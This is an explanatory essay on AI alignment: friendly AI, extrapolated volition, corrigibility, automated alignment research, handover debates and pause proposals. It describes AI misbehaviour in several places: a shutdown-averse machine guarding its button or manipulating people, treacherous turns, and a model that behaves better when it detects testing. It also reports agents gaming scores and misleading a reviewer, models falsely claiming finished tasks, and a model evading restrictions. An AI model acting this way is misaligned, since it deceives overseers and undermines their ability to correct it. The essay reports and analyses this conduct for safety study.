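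## What would it mean to build a friendly AI?

A friendly AI would treat people well even after they could no longer stop it. Good asked for such a machine in a single sentence in 1959. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, named the idea and tried to work out which design features would produce it. He expected the first superintelligent machine to reach that level by rewriting its own program. People would choose only the first version's goals, so that version would have to aim to keep its goals good through every rewrite.

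As Bostrom points out, a machine resists changes to its aims. This resistance is dangerous if the aims are wrong, but the friendly AI proposal depends on it. Yudkowsky later gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he wants people to live and can foresee what the pill would do. A machine with good aims would likewise refuse a rewrite that it expected to make it cruel.

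Unfortunately, it would also protect its programmers' mistakes. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the machine to allow for being wrong about its goals. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), his message announcing the book, lists "Bayesian programmer-affirmed supergoals" among its topics. A supergoal is a goal the machine pursues for its own sake, and the machine treats what its programmers tell it as evidence about what that goal should be. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to its programmers wanting a cancer cure even if people get hurt, and 20% to their wanting one only if nobody does. The programmers then object to a harmful experiment. If that objection is fifty times as likely on the second reading, the machine should raise the probability of that reading to about 93%. A machine with the fixed goal of finding a cure, even if people get hurt, would treat the objection as an obstacle.

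The message also lists "ethical injunctions", rules the machine would keep even when its reasoning seemed to justify breaking them, because that reasoning might be wrong. Two other topics on the list are failures to avoid: "subgoal stomp", where a means replaces the goal it was meant to serve, as with the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests, and "wireheading", where a machine tampers with its own measure of success.

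Alex_Altair says in a summary, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, that building a friendly AI takes understanding, whereas programmers who only want to build an AI of some kind can make up for a lack of understanding with powerful computers. Cheaper computing therefore makes unfriendly AI easier to build relative to friendly AI. This seems right, and frontier models support it to some extent, since developers trained them at enormous scale without fully understanding how they work.

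### What people would want if they knew more

*Creating Friendly AI* was mostly about how a machine should hold its aims, and less about what those aims should be. Yudkowsky took up the second question in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In a simple example, which LessWrong repeats, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A friend who knew this would give him box B, since Fred would have asked for it if he had known.

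Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict what humanity as a whole would choose if people knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together and were "more the people we wished we were". The AI would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share. Tarleton (2010) explains in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that this avoids programming any particular ethical theory into the machine. If the citizens of ancient Athens had built a superintelligence and fixed their own morals in it, it might still be enforcing slavery. Yudkowsky also wanted to give people no reason to fight over who set the AI's aims.

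Yudkowsky's proposal improves on Good's 1982 idea of asking the machine about ethics, because the machine would predict what people themselves would conclude. Builders would still have to give it the goal of making that prediction honestly and acting on it, so they would have to solve part of the problem before they could use the machine to solve the rest.

What the machine should do is less clear when people's extrapolated wishes conflict. Suppose a drug could stop ageing, and out of a hundred people, 60 want it and 40 want nobody to have it. Of those 40, 25 fear overcrowding and dictators who never die. If these fears are mistaken, the 25 would drop their objection once they knew more, and the split would become 85 to 15. The remaining 15 believe that a human life ought to end, and they would still believe it after learning every fact and hearing every argument.

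All hundred agree that nobody should be forced to take the drug, so the AI would act on that. Their wishes conflict on the drug itself, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where wishes cohere. He also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. But both sides want to prevent something here, since the 15 reject a world without natural death and the 85 reject a ban. The 85 will make the drug unless the AI stops them, which would give the 15 their way. Doing nothing is neutral only if the programmers have already decided that what people would do without the AI is the right starting point. They would also have to decide whether strong wishes count for more than weak ones, and whether to include children, future people or animals.

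People might resolve the disagreement if they can agree on a procedure. Perhaps all hundred, on reflection, would accept separate communities with different rules. Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of answer when he wrote on a mailing list that humanity's extrapolated volition might choose to change the process itself, or to write "some code other than an FAI". Extrapolation would then be a first step that decides what comes next, not necessarily a permanent government. But the 15 might think it wrong for anyone, anywhere, to live for a thousand years, and then separate communities would not satisfy them.

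LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he had confused this first step with a description of a nice place to live. The same page quotes him as saying that trying to write the program with ordinary skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless." Nobody has tried, and people now use the term "extrapolated volition" mainly to ask how good an agent's underlying values are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for example, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that choosing between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be a close call for him.

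### Why a proof cannot vouch for itself

A machine with the right aims still has to preserve them when it rewrites itself. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling them, a million rewrites would have a 63% chance of doing so. This makes mathematical proof attractive, since a valid proof doesn't fail one time in a million. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only on proof, and found that it has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as well as it does.

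Call the two agents the parent and the child. Each takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and both use the same system of logic, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. Before it switches the child on, the parent wants to prove that everything the child does will be safe. It can't check every action in advance, because a parent that could foresee them all would have little use for a cleverer child. It needs a general argument:

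1. The child acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the child does is safe.

The parent can confirm line 1 by reading the child's program. It can't confirm line 2 for every action, even though it trusts T with its own actions. The parent acts only on proof, so it would have to prove line 2 inside T. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that if T can prove "if T proves X, then X", then T can already prove X. So T can prove line 2 for an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If T could prove line 2 for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

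For example, when X is "0 = 1", the claim "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The parent can still trust a child that uses a weaker logic. If we add to T an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, an agent using the enlarged system can approve a child that uses plain T, but not one that uses the enlarged system. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each about the system below it, can therefore approve only ten generations, each logically weaker than its parent, whereas an intelligence explosion needs successors that grow stronger.

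The Löbian obstacle applies only if proof is required. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that instead assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future beliefs. Frontier models don't decide what to do by proving theorems either, and nobody knows how to write "safe" as a theorem about a neural network. So the obstacle will not stop a company from training a successor. But it shows that the simplest kind of guarantee is unavailable even in theory, and whoever approves the successor will have to rely on tests and partial understanding.

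### A machine that accepts correction

If builders may get the machine's aims wrong and cannot prove that those aims will last, they will want to be able to fix it later. A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues studied the simplest case, a machine with a shutdown button.

Suppose the cancer machine scores 10 for finding a cure, and its designers also give it a score for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the shutdown score is 0, the machine loses by being shut down, so it has a reason to guard the button or lie to the people near it. If the score is 20, it gains by being shut down, so it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. A score of 10 would make it indifferent only while it is certain to find the cure, because the score needed changes with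 its chance of finding one.

One of the paper's authors, Stuart Armstrong, had suggested a bonus that always makes up the difference. Let N be the machine's score for its normal work and S its score for shutting down. When someone presses the button, the machine also receives:

bonus = E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

Here E means the average the machine expects. With the bonus added, the machine expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the press.

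The machine's total is now the N it expects in the cases where nobody presses the button, so it can raise the total by changing which cases those are. Suppose its research is equally likely to succeed, for a score of 10, or fail, for a score of 0, so its expected score is 5. If the machine arranges for people to press the button whenever the research fails, only successes remain among the cases where nobody presses it, and the expected score rises to 10 without helping any more patients. An indifferent machine also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

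Companies have gone ahead without a solution. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to a spokesperson quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Training doesn't require a formula for the button, but it also provides no formula for predicting how the AI will behave in new situations.

Corrigibility, unlike friendliness, also requires the machine's operators to have good aims, because a perfectly corrigible machine does what they want. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition partly to avoid giving anyone that much power.

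### A predictor without aims

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a system that has no aims to get wrong. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would not act. One part would invent theories that might account for the data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. The system wouldn't settle on a single theory. It would weigh each one by how probable the data make it:

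P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum includes all the theories, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a drug trial might seriously harm a patient. The risk is 1% under a theory with a 90% probability, and 40% under a rival theory with a 10% probability. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. If the limit is 2%, the trial should not go ahead, even though the risk under the most probable theory is below the limit.

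Bengio and colleagues also wanted the system to treat what people say as something to explain. When a company says its drug is harmless, one explanation is that the drug is harmless, and another is that the company wants to sell it. A system that only imitated human text would be more likely to repeat the claim.

The Scientist AI was meant mainly to speed up research, including safety research, and to act as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This use is attractive because the Scientist AI would not share the agent's incentive to get the action approved.

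A good predictor is close to being an agent, though. Someone could ask it which step would best advance a goal, carry out the step, report the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop without anybody reading the answers. And even if the builders of a Scientist AI never did this, other people could build agents in the usual way. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith makes the general point that those who avoid the problem must either prevent anyone from ever building superintelligent agents or eventually find a way to handle them. A Scientist AI might help with both, but people would still have to choose between them.

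### Using each system to align the next

The leading companies are building agents, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that they have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligent ones under control. Jan Leike explained an early version of the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), when he and Ilya Sutskever were leading a new team at OpenAI. They wanted to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level and have it solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic, but the plan is still in use.

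One plan is to align AI systems in steps. People use existing methods to align a system about as capable as they are, or slightly more capable. They run many copies of it on alignment research and check the results, using other AI systems to help find mistakes. They then use the new methods to align a somewhat more capable system, which does the same for its successor. People therefore never have to directly align a machine far more capable than they are, only the first one in the series.

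Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, relied heavily on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. Most people who couldn't find a bug in a program can see it once somebody points it out. The idea is less reassuring when the work is meant to deceive, or when a research idea sounds convincing and nobody can test it until the next machine is running. When Anthropic's agents outdid two researchers at supervising a stronger model, the experiment had a clear score, which much of alignment research lacks.

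Leike also expects to learn along the way. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Researchers prepare partly by deliberately training small models to misbehave, then checking whether their methods catch the misbehavior. They call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use.

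The plan is a more careful version of Good's idea that the machine would tell people how to control it. Good's adviser would have been ultraintelligent, whereas this one would be close enough to human level for people to check much of its work. But an error in one system can affect every system after it. If each system had a 95% chance of passing on good aims, independently of the others, ten generations would all succeed only about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance each, they would all succeed about 90% of the time. The real odds could be better, because people can repair a mistake they notice, or worse, because a system with bad aims could pass them on deliberately. Irving thinks the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

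### Who would be in charge afterwards

Even if one of these proposals worked perfectly, people might not keep running the world. In late 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue openly about whether their plans amounted to a handover, which means letting AI systems take over decisions that shape society's future.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, started much of the argument with a lecture at Harvard in October. He adapted it into *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives only his own views. Ball describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and decide how to invest better than people do. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to stop managing. When its competitors face the same incentive, people give up control of the economy, and increasingly of politics, without anyone deciding that they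 should. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly assume that human primacy will end, and he calls this the silent consensus.

Dean Ball rejects it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports his view that AI systems may join humanity's conversation, but that the conversation must remain a human one. He would keep it human mainly through agreements between companies and the government not to create certain kinds of AI. The reviewer objects that this could give a few companies a monopoly, which is a fair worry given that Ball works for one of them.

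Ball says people usually voice the consensus in whispers, so most evidence about who accepts it is second-hand. In November the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays the report and Anthropic's denial that this is the company's view.

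A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* is more direct. If radical superintelligence already existed, the commenter doubts that people should still make the important decisions about economic policy and law. If the machines were wiser and kinder, human control would mean worse decisions, and some of those would lead to deaths. The commenter can also imagine good futures in which a single superintelligence enforces a few hard limits, above all on building rivals, and leaves people otherwise free. That is fairly close to what Yudkowsky hoped extrapolated volition might choose. He denied that this would be rule by something outside humanity, but the people living under it would have to rely on the machine's account of what they would have wanted.

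Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the Axios report by pointing out that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange, and this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He is often happy to let AI do narrower work than governing, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wants limits on how independently AI builds the next generation of AI.

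This is a good reply to the claim that people should hand over power because machines would use it better. It is a weaker reply to Ball, who worries about a handover that nobody chooses. Each task a company gives to AI may be harmless on its own, but together the tasks can add up to control of the company. Good imagined a similar case in 1970, in which an adviser gained power because people kept taking its good advice.

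Others have rejected a handover too. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He thinks avoiding one will probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports that Leike has also disavowed the silent consensus. Leike's position is hard to reconcile with a plan in which AI systems do most of the alignment research. If people can no longer follow that research, the AI systems will in effect be choosing their successors' goals, which may be the most important decision of all.

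Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has concentrated on finding out how far automation has gone. According to Mowshowitz, it warns about the risks of a handoff and wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would not keep people in control, but without them a government might learn of a handoff only after it had happened.

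Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on safety at OpenAI, has gone further towards a plan. In March he wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In his later proposal, as Mowshowitz summarises it, people would use aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep the aligned ones far enough ahead that no misaligned system could endanger the world. Barak doesn't think the current path leads to that outcome. His proposal needs a cap on the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one or enforce it.

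Mowshowitz concludes that "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handing over power to machines is a bad outcome, have nothing better to offer, and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser machines. He considers every alternative he has seen worse or too unstable to last. In *AI #196* he adds that if people can't avoid handing over power without doing something worse, perhaps they should not build such machines.

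He has shown only that nobody has offered a plan that convinces him, so a good one may still exist. But the instability he describes is a serious problem. To keep people in charge of superintelligent machines, every company and country would have to keep making its own decisions, even when letting the machines decide was faster and more profitable. Inspectors could look for a data centre, but it would be much harder to tell whether an official who approves a machine's advice is still making the decision.

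## Can a friendly AI be built in time?

Yudkowsky, who proposed friendly AI in 2001, now doubts that anyone will build one in time, though he still thinks it can be done. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He expects the methods that work to look simple in hindsight, like a small change to artificial neurons that made large networks much easier to train but took researchers decades to find. He fears that the builders of superintelligence will not have decades, and that their first serious mistake will kill them.

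He would accept a machine that could carry out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. So the objection that perfect alignment is an unreasonable standard doesn't apply to his argument.

### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn from failures. Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once a machine is capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. He calls the first use of such a machine the "first critical try". People can learn a great deal from weaker systems before then.

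Suppose each method of alignment has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. If people can survive failures and try ten methods, the chance that at least one works is about 97%. If the first failure is fatal, the chance is 30%.

Competition makes it harder to build a friendly AI in time. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The leader therefore can't solve the problem by waiting, or by building only weak and harmless machines. He thought the leader would have to use an aligned machine to do something drastic enough to stop the other projects, and any machine capable of that could also kill everyone. This argument assumes that governments cannot restrain the other projects.

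### Why good behaviour might not last

Nobody can train a superintelligence by letting it try to kill people and then correcting it. The training has to happen where mistakes are harmless and still work where mistakes could kill. Yudkowsky expects such training to fail, partly because a more capable machine has more options. A weak system never has a real chance to overpower its operators, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with one. Researchers can stage such a chance for a weak system, but he expects what it learns there to stop working in a much more intelligent machine.

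Training also acts only on a system's behaviour, so good behaviour can't rule out a treacherous turn. Researchers could look inside the network for signs of bad intentions. But if they penalise what their detector finds, they are partly training the system to have bad intentions that the detector misses.

Yudkowsky also expects a machine's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its aims do. If it is wrong about how bridges work, its bridges fall down and it can learn from that. Nothing similar corrects an aim that fits every training example but differs from the intended one elsewhere. His main evidence is that evolution selected people for having children, yet it produced people who use contraception.

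In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case to general readers and concluded that governments should ban superintelligence. They argue that AI systems are grown rather than designed, because developers understand the training procedure but not why the resulting network behaves as it does. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but people invented sweeteners that provide none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals just as far from what its trainers intended. They compare alignment to launching a space probe, which has to work after it can no longer be repaired.

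These are good reasons not to treat a clean test record as proof of good aims. They are weaker support for Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. For disaster to be that likely, training would have to go wrong almost every time, and in a way that leaves the machine caring too little about people to spare them. Evolution is only one example, and it works very differently from the way an AI company trains a machine.

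### An institute gives up on its own plan

Yudkowsky's pessimism also comes from trying to solve the problem. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because it assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it then called the friendly AI problem.

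The institute was still confident in 2010. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) called friendly AI the institute's "primary approach" and thought a treaty restricting AI would be difficult to enforce. They hoped people could read a machine's aims from its program. For example, someone inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could see that it was searching for winning positions, even without knowing whether it would beat the world champion. Nobody can yet read a frontier model's aims from its weights in this way.

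MIRI concentrated on the theory of intelligent agents from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In 2023 the institute's main objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon says MIRI made this change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. He still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but rated every other plan he knew of lower.

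MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time. That December, a member of its communications team replied to a forum post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the change, arguing in a note to the strategy update that research was still where MIRI could contribute most in the medium to long term. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, so MIRI had kept its goal and changed only its view of the timing.

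This history is evidence that the problem is hard, because these researchers badly wanted to solve it and had a head start of many years. But MIRI was a small institute, and much of its theory concerned idealised agents, such as ones that act only on proof, which were quite different from the systems companies eventually built. MIRI's failure is therefore weaker evidence against methods that work directly on trained networks, although MIRI is pessimistic about those too.

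### What the critics say

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He accepted that there would be a first critical try but thought people could learn a fair amount about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky grants that they can learn something, so the two disagree about how much of what they learn will still apply to a dangerous machine.

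Clara Collier made a similar point in her *Asterisk* magazine review of the 2025 book. The single-try argument is strongest if AI jumps from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful, and she complained that the book does little to show that it will. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the one before, the last safe machine will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and most of what people learned from the safe one should still apply.

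This is a good reply, but gradual progress in ability can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. A prisoner who gets a little stronger every week may not try the cell door until he is strong enough to force it. By then the guards would have plenty of experience with him, and all of it would have been reassuring.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's analogy with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately test a system in many situations, look inside it and retrain it when they dislike the result. He also thought the book moved too quickly from an AI with imperfect aims to one that would take over the world. Language models give this objection some support, because they have already learned concepts such as harm from human writing. That makes them easier to train to avoid harm than a system that has to learn the concept from rewards alone. Knowing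 the concept helps less with checking that they have adopted the aim of avoiding harm.

### AI researchers working on alignment

If AI can do alignment research, safety work might speed up along with everything else. The most detailed test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They chose ten known failures, including deception, seeking power, flattering users and obeying harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to behave better.

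An agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then had about half an hour on one chip to train the model. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score it had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents shared their results and kept working for up to 48 hours.

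The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in the paper's additional runs on flattery, complete teams of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for addressing one of the failures. The researchers covered seven failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all of them, after 6.4 hours on average. But for three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. The comparison also favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. However,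 an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

Another experiment came closer to the companies' plan to have each AI system align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised that version's score on an automated behaviour test to 65%. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on this same test, which probably inflated the result, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

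The agents also cheated, and the monitors confirmed this in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. None of this affected the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The study is strong evidence that AI can help fix known, measurable faults in present models, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. They warn that harder failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time. Each experiment would then take far longer than half an hour, and alignment could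 improve more slowly than ability.

### A convincing safety case can still be wrong

Besides fixing measured faults, someone has to judge whether all the evidence shows that a more capable machine is safe before a company runs it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems doing alignment research could get this judgement badly wrong even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

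Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about tasks that have no clear right answer and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. If people train AIs to do research by rewarding work that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task 29% of the time. People can usually catch such errors now, but the work will get harder to check.

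Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a company runs ten tests on a machine that is secretly pursuing its own aims, and each test has a 50% chance of missing this. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a blind spot that makes them all fail, the machine will pass every test about 5% of the time, roughly fifty times as often. AIs that do research and have the same weights and training are especially likely to share blind spots, so running more copies of them doesn't help.

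Scientists in other fields eventually correct such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. Later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon this belief, which had done little harm. If researchers wrongly believe that a superintelligence is safe, they might not get a second experiment. This is Yudkowsky's single-try argument, but it doesn't require his near-certainty that the first try will fail.

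Bowkis and colleagues do not conclude that automated alignment research is hopeless. They suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, and measuring whether AI assistance helps them reach the right answer. Success would be encouraging, but someone would still have to decide whether the same methods work on problems that no expert can judge.

### Better behaviour, greater risk

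A better-aligned model can still pose more risk if it is more capable. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company called that model its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin", but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. If a new model were half as likely to do something harmful but could do ten times as much damage, the expected damage would be five times as large.

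In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported the best scores yet for one of its models on an automated test of behaviour and rated the overall alignment risk as "very low". Monitoring caught the model trying to get round restrictions or reach services it had no right to use in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked, which could still be almost 100 per million. Anthropic judged that the model made these attempts to finish the user's task, and found no sign that it was pursuing an aim of its own.

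In September Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents in hacking tests that summer had made the company less certain. The change is small, but it shows that the rating depends on what the company has noticed. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, had already argued that some of Anthropic's reassuring verdicts on an earlier model were more confident than its methods justified, though it did not claim that the model was unsafe.

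In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz thinks the risk is rising because abilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. He considers the absence of a disaster so far only modest evidence against this. Anthropic's ratings fit his view, but they are judgements about existing models, and nobody can extrapolate from them to a superintelligence.

Another problem is that models can tell when someone is testing them. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported training models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information or secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test unlike those used in training. But the models sometimes reasoned that they were in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made them behave better, so the real improvement may be smaller. The result concerns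 older models and fairly simple situations. It still bears more directly on superintelligence than the other findings do, because the problem should grow as systems become more capable and probably better at recognising tests.

Anthropic, which employs a co-author of the August study, does not think AI can take over the work yet. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei said that AI is an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research, but that people may not be able to trust what it produces. He also repeated the company's view from early November that it would not be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision.

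Tests can still prevent harm when a model fails them. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision shows that a company can find a fault in a current model and hold the model back, even at a commercial cost. It leaves open whether the company knows how to remove the fault, and how long it would wait if a competitor were about to release something similar.

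## What would halting superintelligence involve?

OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and can reverse that decision. A halt would take such decisions away from companies by forbidding some kinds of AI development. Proposals range from abandoning whole fields of research to slowing the leading companies down without making anything illegal.

### Giving up fields of research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He feared intelligent robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines built out of individual molecules) because all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, something that copies itself can keep doing harm long after its maker has lost control of it. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant that people would stop developing the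 most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up without waiting for other countries. He thought inspectors could verify relinquishment in a similar way, though on a much larger scale. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to speak out when others broke it.

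Joy did not list the research to forbid, and for AI such a list would have been hard to write. Many of the chips that later trained large neural networks descended from graphics chips for video games, which someone who wanted to relinquish superintelligence in 2000 would have had little reason to ban.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He agreed that people should give up some technologies, but he thought Joy's proposal was far too broad. He argued that abandoning a whole field would mean losing the cures it might bring, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. He also expected the work to continue in secret, while responsible researchers would no longer be developing defences against it.

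Kurzweil favoured what he called fine-grained relinquishment. One of his examples was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. This would allow all other work in nanotechnology to continue.

A ban on superintelligence would likewise forbid one kind of machine and leave the rest of AI alone, though Kurzweil himself was looking forward to superintelligence. But the line is harder to draw than in his example. A designer can leave self-copying out of a device, whereas a neural network gets its useful and its dangerous abilities from much the same training. A narrow ban therefore needs a criterion that separates the forbidden machine from the useful ones. Most proposals use either the amount of training compute or how well the finished machine performs.

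### Six months or indefinitely

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. In March 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders's office quoted these terms in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release about a bill to pause AI development.

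The letter asked laboratories to spend the six-month pause working with independent experts on shared safety rules, which would ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Laboratories could still sell GPT-4, train smaller models and look for better algorithms, so nearly all AI work would have remained legal. No leading company paused, and the pause would have been hard to enforce as written because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute.

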